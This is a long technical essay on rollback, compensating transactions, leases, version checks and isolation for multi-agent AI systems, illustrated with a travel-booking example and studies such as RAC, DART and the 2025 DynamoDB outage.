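The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the booker orders a transfer from the airport to the hotel, it should cancel the transfer before it cancels the hotel booking.

Suppose the planner has found a cheaper hotel and a refundable fare, and the trip also needs a 60-euro airport transfer. The total of 1,410 euros is within the budget, but the transfer turns out to be sold out.

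| Step | What happens | Net amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the hotel | Costs 450 | 450 |
| T₂: buy the flight | Costs 900 | 1,350 |
| T₃: book the transfer | Fails | 1,350 |
| C₂: return the flight | Refunds 780, after a fee of 120 | 570 |
| C₁: cancel the hotel | Refunds 420, after a fee of 30 | 150 |

The saga has worked as guaranteed, but the traveller has paid 150 euros for no trip. A person would probably have taken a taxi and kept the trip. The saga only determines how to undo the completed steps, so some component first has to decide whether the failure justifies undoing them.

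Now suppose the airline refunds the flight, but the hotel's booking system is down. The runtime retries the hotel cancellation every minute. The booking system comes back at 18:20, after the deadline, and rejects the cancellation. The traveller has paid 570 euros and has a hotel booking but no flight. The steps that took effect are T₁, T₂ and C₂, a sequence that matches neither of the two permitted endings.

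The guarantee therefore depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, require that a compensation complete once it starts, because aborting it makes no sense. A runtime can't enforce this on a hotel the way a database can for data it controls, so it needs a fallback, such as alerting a person while there is still time to phone the hotel.

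*Rollback on Failures*, from the documentation of the durable-execution product Restate, shows how to build a saga around an agent. Each booking tool adds its cancellation to an undo list, and if the run fails permanently, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order. The tool adds the cancellation before it makes the booking, and the cancellation uses a number from the original request, not one the hotel returns. The cancellation can therefore run even if the hotel's reply never arrived, though a delayed booking request could still take effect afterwards. Restate advises developers to make compensations idempotent and to handle cases where there is nothing left to cancel.

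### When a compensation is good enough

Other people may act on a purchase before it is refunded. Databases usually prevent the equivalent problem by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits. Without this protection, undoing one transaction can require undoing the transactions that read its results, then those that read theirs. Korth and colleagues studied what happens if the system leaves the later work in place and compensates only for the original transaction.

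A compensation is sound if two histories that begin in the same state also end in the same state. The first history contains the original transaction, the later work that depended on it, and the compensation. The second contains only the later work. A sound compensation therefore leaves the data as if the original transaction had never happened.

Korth and colleagues proved that a compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each operation of the later work. The operations can then be swapped one at a time until the compensation directly follows the original transaction and the two cancel out. This is why subtracting the planner's 200 euros works when the traveller's only later change was to add 100.

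The model also treats reading a value as an operation, because it changes what the reader has stored. Suppose the booker reads the raised budget of 1,700 euros and buys a trip for 1,650. Undoing the planner's change then leaves the trip 150 euros over budget, because the read doesn't commute with the subtraction. Agents read almost everything into their context before they act, so few of their compensations are likely to be sound in this sense.

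An unsound compensation can still be acceptable. In an example from the same paper, a flight has 100 seats, 95 of them taken, and the airline has turned away ten requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. A second customer asks for three seats and the airline turns the request away, bringing the total to eleven. The first customer then cancels.

| | Seats taken | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
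| After the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the first customer had never called | 98 | 10 |

The end states differ, so the compensation isn't sound. Korth and colleagues call the result intuitively acceptable and define weaker standards that allow it. One requires any consistency rule that would have held without the original transaction to hold after the compensation too. Here the rule is that reservations never exceed seats, and there are 95 reservations for 100 seats. But the second customer still has no seat and might not find the result acceptable. The airline could keep a waiting list and have the cancellation move people from it into the free seats, which is more than an exact undo would do.

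How good the standard is therefore depends on how good the written rules are. The theory also excludes what Gray had called real actions, such as dispensing cash.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Compensation assumes that the operator knows which actions were wrong. After a bad configuration change or a software bug, the damage may be spread over thousands of entries. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo facility for this situation, using an email server as their test case. It has three steps:

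1. **Rewind:** the operator returns the whole server, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to a time before the damage.
2. **Repair:** the operator fixes the cause, with no restriction on what to change.
3. **Replay:** the system carries out again everything that users and incoming mail had requested since then.

If an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it discards genuine mail for two days, restoring a backup would fix the filter but lose two days of mail. Replaying the mail through the corrected filter would deliver the genuine messages.

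This works because the rewind and the replay use different kinds of record. The rewind copies back old data without interpreting it, so it doesn't matter how the data became corrupt. The replay can't use copied data, because that would restore the corruption. Instead, a program in front of the server records what each user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did. The program also converts relative times into absolute ones, which avoids the problem with "tomorrow" described earlier. Replay runs the same code as normal operation, so that code gets the constant testing that Candea and Fox wanted for recovery code.

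For an agent, the equivalent record would contain the traveller's instructions and edits, but not the planner's model outputs. If a faulty currency conversion has corrupted the trip record, an operator could rewind the record, fix the conversion and reapply the traveller's edits. This replay must exclude the booker's purchases.

Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. For example, a corrected filter may remove a message that its recipient read yesterday. Brown and Patterson's system checks for such contradictions during replay and, when it finds one, runs a compensation written for the application. They accept changes that nobody outside the system has seen, since those are the benefit of the repair.

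### Undoing one component's changes

When several agents work on a project, an operator often needs selective undo, which removes one agent's changes and keeps those of the others. Restoring the whole project from a snapshot doesn't do this, because it also discards everything the other agents and people have done since the snapshot.

Korth and colleagues give a general rule, which works entry by entry:

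| Who changed the entry | Its value after the undo |
|---|---|
| Only the component being undone | The starting value |
| Only others | The current value |
| Both | The starting value with only the others' changes applied |

Suppose the planner has switched the trip from the Astoria to the Bristol and raised the budget by 200 euros, while the traveller has raised the budget by another 100 euros and added a seat preference. Undoing the planner's changes restores the Astoria and lowers the budget by 200 euros to 1,600, but keeps the traveller's 100 euros and seat preference.

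The rule leaves indirect effects in place. If the notifier read the new hotel's name and added the Bristol's address to the itinerary, the address stays because only the notifier changed that entry. The trip record then lists the Astoria at the Bristol's address. To find such leftovers, the runtime needs a record of what each change was based on. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every side effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to compensate.

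Hermes has a simpler form of selective undo, designed to keep the agent's rollback from overwriting a person's edits. According to Nous Research's documentation, Hermes keeps a ledger with a fingerprint of each file it writes with its editing tools, and a rollback compares these fingerprints with the current files. If a file no longer matches what Hermes last wrote, or Hermes never wrote it, the rollback leaves it alone and lists it as a hand-edit. The user can add `--all` to restore those files too. Hermes also saves the current state before rolling back, so the user can reverse the rollback.

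The ledger tracks whole files, so it can't handle the case in the last row of the table. If the agent rewrites a function and a person then corrects a typo in the same file, a rollback leaves the whole file unchanged, including the agent's rewrite. The ledger also omits changes the agent makes through shell commands, so under the documented rule a rollback would keep them as if a person had made them. If the ledger is empty, however, Hermes falls back to a full restore. A rollback after an agent has worked only through shell commands could therefore overwrite the user's own edits, which the ledger is meant to prevent.

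Nous Research recommends giving each agent its own working copy when several work on the same project. An operator can then discard one agent's copy without affecting the others, at least until someone merges them.

### Agent systems that undo

Rollback is still rare in research on long-running agents. Ding and colleagues found a mechanism for it in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. An early proposal was *GoEX* (2024), a runtime that lets an agent act and has a person check the result afterwards. It offers undo for mistaken actions, and damage confinement to limit what an action can affect.

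*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) applies undo to agents that repair faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try a repair, and an undo agent reverses any repair that makes matters worse. A failed attempt must not leave the service in a worse state than before, so the system can safely try something else. Chen and colleagues call this requirement transactional no-regression. On two collections of test faults, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents. The improvement can't all be credited to undo, because the systems differed in several other ways. Cloud repair also suits undo unusually well, because the operator controls most of what the agent changes.

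*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of planning agents. A language model writes a plan that pairs each operation with a compensating one, and a separate component, rather than the agents themselves, validates the results. The system also saves the information a later compensation will need, such as a booking number, which might otherwise drop out of the context window.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that this depends too much on the model, which may choose the wrong compensation or give it the wrong inputs. In RAC, the agent chooses its actions as usual, and ordinary code records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and only then compensates for everything in the log in reverse order. It adds a summary to the agent's context so that the agent knows, for example,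 that its flight booking has been cancelled.

RAC takes the pairs of actions and compensations from the developer's settings or the tool's own description. If neither has them, it asks a language model for them, and most of the tests used this fallback.

On customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in 97–100% of runs, compared with 45–90% for a plain LangGraph agent. These rates count handing the case to a human as success. On telecom problems, RAC actually completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM completed 2%.

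Perera and colleagues also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the last one, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts per task with each of two models:

| Task | Model | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
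| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third booking fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best overall, but three attempts is a very small sample. The last task is the closest to a real saga, and with the stronger model every system failed it every time. The SagaLLM results come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair before it would run. When they removed SagaLLM's limits for one task, it got stuck in a replanning loop, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If each had been a hotel cancellation with a 30-euro fee, they would have cost about a million euros in total.

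If a compensation fails, RAC reports the error to the user and, in the published pseudocode, ends the rollback. In the trip example, if the airline refused the refund, RAC would never try to cancel the hotel. Continuing with any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one would be better.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues defend this simplification because raising an error for every action without an opposite would stop an agent from even printing text. But the tools without a compensation include those that can do the most lasting harm, and RAC would treat sending an email the same way as printing a line on the screen.

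### Has anyone relied on the result?

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers whether anything has already used an action's result, whereas the systems above check whether the action has an opposite. In the paper's example, one part of a scheduling assistant reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and another picks a time and sends invitations. The calendar data then turn out to be out of date. The runtime can easily roll back the first part and run it again, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

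DART is a runtime that checks for this before a rollback. It identifies which piece of the task failed and considers only that piece's checkpoints. It rejects a checkpoint if a later, finished piece has used the output that the rollback would discard, or if the rollback would go back past an effect that the developer has marked as not to be undone. It restores the most recent checkpoint that remains. If there is none, it reruns the whole task instead.

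One form-filling task failed after the agent had submitted a schedule. Returning to the start of the failed piece never worked because the piece began before the submission. DART returned to a checkpoint after the submission, repeated one step and recovered in about 1.1 seconds, while rerunning the whole task took 29 steps and 35 seconds. LangGraph's own restore failed in a matching test.

DART allowed 35 of 47 attempted recoveries and blocked the other 12. Seven of the blocked recoveries would have crossed a forbidden effect, and five would have discarded a result already in use. An audit by Yang and colleagues found that none of the 35 allowed recoveries was unsafe and none of the 12 blocks was unnecessary. With only 35 allowed recoveries, finding no unsafe ones is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

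DART relies on a person to declare in advance what each piece reads, writes and changes externally, so it can't detect undeclared use. It also responds only to failures that produce a visible signal, and a calendar that is merely out of date may not produce one.

Running the whole task again is unsafe in the calendar example unless the agent first cancels the old invitations. Otherwise, they would remain in everyone's calendars alongside the new ones. Yang and colleagues call a full rerun "always safe but wasteful", which is true of their tests. Blocking a rollback prevents one inconsistency, but the operator still has to deal with the wrong invitations.

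### "Agents may act freely if every action can be undone"

This argument is attractive because checking an agent's work afterwards takes less of a person's time than approving each step. It holds for an agent that edits files in its own workspace, where a person reviews the result before anyone uses it. In other settings, undo must also reverse effects outside the workspace, which it usually cannot do.

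Undoing an agent's action doesn't undo people's reactions to it. If the notifier announces a trip and the traveller then turns down another client, cancelling the flight doesn't bring that client back. Trofimov and Novikov say a runtime can't compensate for such reactions because no component of the agent produced them. They add that nobody can arrange in advance how an unknown outsider will react, so the only reliable control is over whether and when an effect becomes visible. In one of their examples, an agent sends invitations that name a meeting room and then releases the room. Even if it could recall the invitations, people might already have acted on them.

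Some harm is done before the undo begins. An agent that deletes a shop's order database may restore every entry an hour later, but customers who couldn't order in that hour have gone elsewhere. A password that was public for a minute has to be treated as stolen, even after the page is taken down. In these cases, perfectly restoring the agent's own data would make the damage look smaller than it was.

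The argument also holds only if every label is right. If a developer labels 99% of actions correctly and errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions an agent carries out is wrongly labelled. Labels go out of date as well, as the hotel's 18:00 deadline shows, and RAC treats unknown actions as harmless by default.

A better policy is to delay irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded. If the flight is non-refundable, the booker first reserves the hotel and the transfer, which can still be cancelled, and then buys the flight. The notifier writes to the traveller last. If the flight has sold out, the booker cancels the hotel and the transfer, and the notifier hasn't told the traveller about a trip that won't take place. Atomix and Cordon, two systems for agents, build this delay into the runtime by holding actions until a commit.

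The fare may rise while the booker holds back from buying the flight, and any step that needs the airline's confirmation number has to wait too. The policy of holding back also fails if two actions are irreversible and each is useless without the other. If the hotel is non-refundable too, the second purchase may fail after the first has gone through, leaving the traveller with half a trip. The booker could ask the airline to hold the seat for a day, which turns the first step into one it can cancel. If the airline doesn't offer that, the traveller has to decide, before the booker buys anything, whether to take the risk.

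## The component that wakes up late: expired locks and stale plans

A pause can damage shared state even if nobody rolls anything back. If an operator pauses the planner after it reads the trip record but before it writes the record back, the planner can later overwrite changes the booker made during the pause. This is called a lost update, and the longer the pause, the more of the booker's work it can erase.

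### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

The usual protection is a lock, a permission that only one component can hold at a time. The planner takes the lock before it reads the trip record and releases it after writing, and the booker has to wait until then. But if the planner crashes while holding the lock, the booker waits forever. Most distributed systems therefore use leases, which are locks that expire after a fixed time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989.

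A component can be paused for longer than its lease lasts, as Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, pointed out. With a 30-second lease on the trip record, this could happen:

| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The planner takes the lease, receives token 33 and reads the record |
| 4 | The planner checks the clock and finds 26 seconds left |
| 5 | The planner pauses for 45 seconds, just before writing |
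| 30 | The planner's lease expires |
| 32 | The booker takes the lease, receives token 34 and reads the record |
| 35 | The booker writes the confirmation number, with token 34 |
| 50 | The planner resumes and writes its old copy, with token 33 |

The tokens are fencing tokens, numbers that rise each time the lock service grants the lease. Each component sends its token with every write, and the storage service records the highest one it has received. At second 50 it has already received token 34, so it rejects the planner's write and keeps the confirmation number. If the storage service ignored the tokens, it would accept the write.

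The planner checked the clock, but only before the pause. Checking again later would not help, because another pause can always come between the last check and the write. The write can also arrive late. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds, three times the length of this lease. Only the storage service can compare the tokens at the moment the write takes effect.

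Kleppmann was mainly concerned with unintended pauses, such as those for garbage collection, when a program stops to free memory. These pauses are usually short but have lasted several minutes. A program that resumes after its lock has expired may still write to shared data as if it held the lock, a bug the database HBase once had. An operator who deliberately pauses an agent creates the same problem, and the pause is often much longer.

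The booker should also send its token when it reads the record. Otherwise the planner could resume at second 33, before the storage service has received token 34, and its write would succeed. The booker would then overwrite the planner's changes with a copy it had read a second earlier. The highest token received also has to stay outside the recovery boundary, because a rollback that reset it to 32 would make token 33 acceptable again.

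### The dispute over Redlock

Kleppmann's article criticized Redlock, a locking method for the data store Redis. A client requests the same lease from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds the lock if a majority grant it. Kleppmann objected that Redlock does not issue a rising number with each lock and that its safety depends on timing. For example, one client may hold the lock on servers A, B and C when C's clock jumps forward and the lease there expires early. A second client can then obtain C, D and E, so both clients have a majority.

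Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock, replied the next day on his blog, antirez (2016). He agreed that Redis should switch to a type of clock that nobody can set forward or back. But he rejected another of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way. Redlock checks the time again after the replies arrive and discards a lease that has already run out. He seems to be right about this example. He acknowledged that a pause after that second check is still dangerous, but noted that this is true of every lock that expires.

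His main objection was to fencing tokens. He argued that if the storage service can reject a late write, it can resolve the conflict itself, so it is unclear why anyone would also need a strong lock. Locks are most useful when the service can't do this, for instance when a program calls another company's service. He also argued that Redlock's random tokens are enough if the storage service can compare values. The planner puts its token in the record when it starts work and later writes only if that token is still there. If the booker has replaced it, the write fails.

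Kleppmann conceded that the reply made some good points but stood by his conclusions. In practice the two positions are closer than they seem, since both remedies need the storage service to reject the late write. Sanfilippo's later documentation, *The Redlock Algorithm*, recommends fencing tokens for critical applications and describes the remaining disagreement as whether Redlock's timing checks are sufficient in real conditions.

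An operator can put such a check in front of the trip record, but can't make the airline check tokens from someone else's lock service. A lease makes it less likely that two components buy the flight at once, but doesn't rule it out. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that avoid duplicate work, where a failure might cost a few cents or send an email twice, from locks that prevent corruption. By that standard, a lease alone is good enough for the notifier's reminders but not for the booker's purchases.

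### The DynamoDB outage

In October 2025, a delayed component with an old plan disabled one of Amazon's main database services, DynamoDB, in its Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud division, two kinds of component keep these entries up to date. A DNS Planner regularly produces plans that list which servers should receive traffic. Three DNS Enactors, each able to do the whole job alone, apply the plans to DynamoDB's various names. The outage began as follows:

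1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and began applying it to the names one by one.
2. It fell far behind, while the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newest plans to every name. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its only check was by then out of date.
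5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which left the main name without any addresses.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, programs that looked up this name could not connect.

AWS engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that the Enactors did use an expiring lock. The first Enactor fell behind because it failed to get the lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt. But it held the lock legitimately when it installed the old plan. A fencing token would not have stopped it, because its lease was the newest even though its plan was old. To prevent this, the system would have had to compare the ages of the two plans again in the same transaction that replaced one with the other. The clean-up had a similar flaw, since it selected plans by age without checking whether they were still in use.

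Normally the next plan would soon have repaired the damage. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could roll back quickly. Howard said the code could not handle a pointer to a plan that no longer existed. Each update saved the pointer and the new plan in one transaction, so both failed and no Enactor could install any plan. In Computer Enhance's *dynamodb dont leave me hanging*, a programmer doubts that this is the full explanation, because a straightforward program would have copied the deleted plan's name.

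Engineers identified the DNS entries as the cause by 12:38 am and had restored them manually by 2:25. Many of their recovery tools didn't work because they needed a working Enactor. AWS then switched off the DNS automation worldwide, and had deployed a fix in every region by 28 October. When its engineers modelled the system in TLA+, they found that the original design was correct and that later changes had introduced the fault. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that the lock, the clean-up, the transactions, the rollback pointer and the use of several Enactors were all meant to make the system more reliable.

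Leases also prolonged the outage. The software that manages Amazon's rented servers holds a lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to keep these leases active, so many expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and the last leases were only back at 5:28 am, three hours after the database. A short lease frees a machine quickly if its manager crashes, but an outage in a shared service can then make thousands of leases expire together.

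### Agents that wait for days

An agent that needs a person's approval may stay paused over a weekend. Frameworks make this easy, and *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) recommends saving a checkpoint, waiting for the reviewer and then continuing with the same state. But if the planner saves that state on Friday and the traveller approves the trip on Monday, the fare, the budget and the booker's permissions may all have changed.

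Designs differ in what they check before carrying out an approved action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete tool call and continues from that point after approval. This prevents the agent from altering what the person approved, but the paper describes no new check of the outside world. In *Right to History* (2026), the system reruns its checks on the approved action because permissions may have changed during the wait. This would stop a booker that had lost its right to buy, but it would not detect a higher fare. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the state at the time the person gave it. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid.

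Security researchers call this gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in language-model agents, using 66 realistic tasks. They combined three countermeasures, one of which merges separate tools into one so that less can happen between calls. The combination reduced vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

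### Version checks before writing

A version check works without holding a lock while the agent is paused. The storage service gives each record a version number and raises it with every change. If the planner read version 11 of the trip record, it sends a write that the service applies only if the record is still at version 11. If the booker has since changed the record, it is now at version 12, so the service rejects the write and the planner has to read the record again.

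The service must compare the versions and write in a single step, because a separate check can be out of date by the time the write happens, which is also why checking the clock failed. The component also should not rely on the model to remember the version number. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, replayed actions proposed by small open models and found that 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the number, and none did when the runtime kept it.

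But a new version doesn't always make the planned action wrong. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may refund up to 100 pounds and is waiting for approval to refund 80. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to 90, but not if the limit falls to 50 or another worker has already paid it. A version check treats all four changes alike. With a condition check instead, the developer writes down what must still be true, such as "the amount is within the limit", and the system tests that before acting.

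Zheng, Long and colleagues compared these approaches on sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting an approved role, in a real database. In their scripted test, the record's version had changed in 2,880 of 3,520 decisions. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 of these cases (56%) and was harmless in the other 1,280 (44%). The researchers chose this mix themselves, so it doesn't show how often a change matters in practice, but it does allow a fair comparison of the checks:

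| Check before writing | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions, share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record's version changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the written conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record briefly, check the conditions, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

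The version check stopped every unsafe write, but it also blocked about half of the actions that the condition check completed safely. Its 80% figure is below 100% only because some harmless changes affected other data and didn't change the record's version. The brief lock did best because competing changes had to wait until the agent had written. The lock is typically held for well under a millisecond, whereas holding it over a weekend while the agent waits for approval would block everyone else.

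When the researchers timed the change to fall between the check and the write, checking the conditions separately just before writing did no better than not checking. With realistic timing, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe, so a developer who tests such a check a few hundred times might see no failure.

Blocking every stale action stops more safe work when the data changes often. In a timed test, sixteen programs kept changing the data, 70% of their changes were harmless, and each agent waited 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. The version check completed 33.5% of attempts safely, compared with 77.8% for the condition check and 3.5% for the check on the whole system. An agent that waits three days for approval on a busy record will almost always find a new version, so a strict version check would make it start again each time and perhaps ask for a new approval.

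### What a condition check can miss

A condition check only protects against changes that its author thought of. Zheng, Long and colleagues tried five hazards that the written conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expires before the agent uses it. The condition check let all five through. The version check stopped three, because those three changed the record itself. In 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe cases, Lyu and colleagues left out the record that an action depended on a critical fact, and about the same share of unsafe actions went through.

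The version check may therefore be worth its false alarms for rare, irreversible actions. The two checks can also work together. If the version has changed, the component rechecks the conditions, and if a change affects something no condition covers, it asks a person.

Neither check covers facts stored in another system unless the final write checks those too. Lyu and colleagues changed a refund policy after the agent's last check but before the refund. All 100 refunds went through when the database compared only the order's version, but it rejected all 100 when it also compared the policy's version in the same transaction. No transaction covers both the trip record and the airline's prices, but if the airline accepts a maximum price with each order, it can refuse the purchase when the fare has risen above that maximum.

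A refusal also has to give the model useful information. Zheng, Long and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often the agents tried them again. When the agents were told only that the version had changed, and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried in 48.2% of cases. Showing them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. These were small models, and larger ones may do better, but the message is easy to improve. For the planner, "the booker has added a confirmation number since you read this record" is more useful than "version conflict".

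## Isolation: keeping unfinished work away from others

A version check stops a component from overwriting newer data, but not from reading data that another component is still changing. That is how the notifier could email the traveller the address of a hotel that the booker later cancelled.

Isolation can mean limiting what a component can reach (confinement), as a sandbox does when it allows access to only one folder and two websites. It can also mean hiding a component's unfinished changes from everyone else until it commits them, as database transactions do.

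A system can sandbox its components, hide their changes until commit, or do both. Sandboxing all three travel components would not have stopped the email, because they all need the trip record. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that stays inside its allowed folder but deletes far too many files there. A sandbox permits this, whereas a system that hides deletions until commit can count them first and refuse. If a system only hides changes, a component with too many permissions can still commit a harmful one.

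### Serialisability

Agents can overspend the budget even when their unfinished work is hidden from each other. Suppose a flight booker and a hotel booker run in parallel and record their purchases as separate entries in the trip record. Each reads the record, finds 1,500 euros left, and spends. Each entry stays hidden until commit, so neither booker sees the other's purchase.

The usual standard for such cases is serialisability. A run is serialisable if the same components could have produced the same outcome by running one after another, in some order.

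| Order | Flight booker | Hotel booker | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booker first | Finds 1,500 left, spends 900 | Finds 600 left, can't afford 700 | 900 |
| Hotel booker first | Finds 800 left, can't afford 900 | Finds 1,500 left, spends 700 | 700 |
| Both at once | Finds 1,500 left, spends 900 | Finds 1,500 left, spends 700 | 1,600 |

Neither order leads to 1,600 euros, so the parallel run is not serialisable. Both orders keep the trip within budget, but neither produces a complete trip. Serialisability guarantees only that any invariant each component preserves when running alone is also preserved when they run in parallel.

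No serial order is equivalent to this run. The flight booker read the record before the hotel's entry existed, so it must come before the hotel booker. The hotel booker also read the record before the flight's entry existed, so it must come before the flight booker. If an arrow from one component to another means "must come before", these two arrows form a cycle. A run without such a cycle is always serialisable.

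Many databases offer a weaker guarantee called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads the data as it was when the transaction began, and the database rejects a transaction only if another has changed the same entry in the meantime. The two bookers add different entries, so both commit, even if together they exceed the budget. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) calls this problem write skew. Snapshot isolation would protect the budget if the trip record instead held a single number for the money left, because both bookers would have to change that number and the database would reject the second.

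Some groups of agents don't need the strongest isolation guarantee. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency in agent systems, suggests that agents in a debate can manage with "read committed", which only prevents them from reading uncommitted changes. These agents each work mostly on their own arguments, whereas agents that edit the same program may need full serialisability.

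Developers sometimes make sure that no two agents write to the same place, but agents can still conflict if one acts on something it read before another changed it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a live cluster of servers, in which two agents never wrote to the same object. One had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while the other had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second copied the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy was set to run the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been set to run the correct version.

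### Working on a private copy

The most direct way to hide unfinished work is to do it on a private copy. Copying everything takes too long, so most methods use copy-on-write. The private copy shares its data with the original and duplicates a piece only when it changes.

| Method | What a discarded copy leaves behind | What merging requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-on-write file system, such as OverlayFS, Btrfs or ZFS | Running processes, changes on other file systems, anything already sent | A separate program that carries the changes back |
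| Git worktree | The same, plus packages installed outside the worktree | Settling conflicts between edited lines, then testing the combined program |
| Database branch | Files, messages, purchases | A database that can merge, then a new check of the invariants |
| Operating-system branch | Messages, purchases, effects on devices | Nothing if only one branch may win, but current versions can't combine several |

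A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a Git repository, with its own branch. In Geng and Neubig (2026), *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, each agent works in its own worktree and resolves its own conflicts when its changes go into the main version. According to Yang and colleagues, this arrangement scored 63.3%, while agents sharing one folder scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the 57.2% for a single agent.

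Git compares lines of text, so it can miss a conflict in meaning. If one agent writes code that calls a function and another renames that function in a different file, Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program fails. Tests on the merged program usually catch this, but the merge can also affect the tests. In an example from *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026), two agents edit the same test file, and after the merge one agent's test setup hides the other's. All the tests pass, although some no longer check what they should.

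Mraz and colleagues also compared running the tasks in such a job in parallel with running them one by one. When the software followed only the planned order of tasks, the parallel run took about 40% less time, but its results contained errors. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one.

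Neon creates a database branch by marking a position in the database's log and sharing all unchanged pages with the original, whereas Dolt stores the data as a versioned tree that it can compare and merge. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, but that Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neither suits an agent that tries out hundreds of possibilities. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports a 1,000-step search in which Neon completed 3% of the steps before reaching its branch limit, and Dolt's PostgreSQL-compatible version completed 17% in two hours.

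Merging database branches can also bring back the budget problem. If one branch adds the flight and the other adds the hotel, the merge detects no conflict between the two new entries, so the software has to add up the prices again afterward.

BranchFS, the file system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), avoids merging. It freezes the original folder while branches exist. The first branch to commit applies its changes to the original, and all the others become invalid. Creating a branch takes less than 0.35 milliseconds whether the folder holds 100 files or 10,000, and committing a one-megabyte change takes about 2 milliseconds.

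This works well when agents compete, for example when three planners each draft a complete itinerary and the traveller needs only one. It doesn't work when they collaborate, for example when one agent books the flight and another the hotel, because committing the flight branch would invalidate the hotel branch. Sun and colleagues likewise give competing agents separate environments and have the system pick a winner, but give collaborating agents branches that they regularly merge.

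Discarding a BranchFS branch removes its files but not its effects on the network, on devices or on other programs. Absolute links that point outside the branch also lead to the real files, so an agent working in a private copy could still cause the same kind of damage as in the September case if it followed one while cleaning up. Wang and Zheng also propose, but have not yet built, a new Linux command, `branch()`, that would reliably end all processes in a losing branch and stop branches from interfering with each other's processes.

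### Why ordinary locks don't fit

A lock held only during each tool call is too weak. The booker releases the lock after reading the trip record and takes it again to write, so another component can change the record while the model is choosing a hotel.

Locking the record for the whole workflow closes this gap, but every other component that needs the record has to wait while the booker works. If a single lock covers everything, even components working on unrelated trips have to wait.

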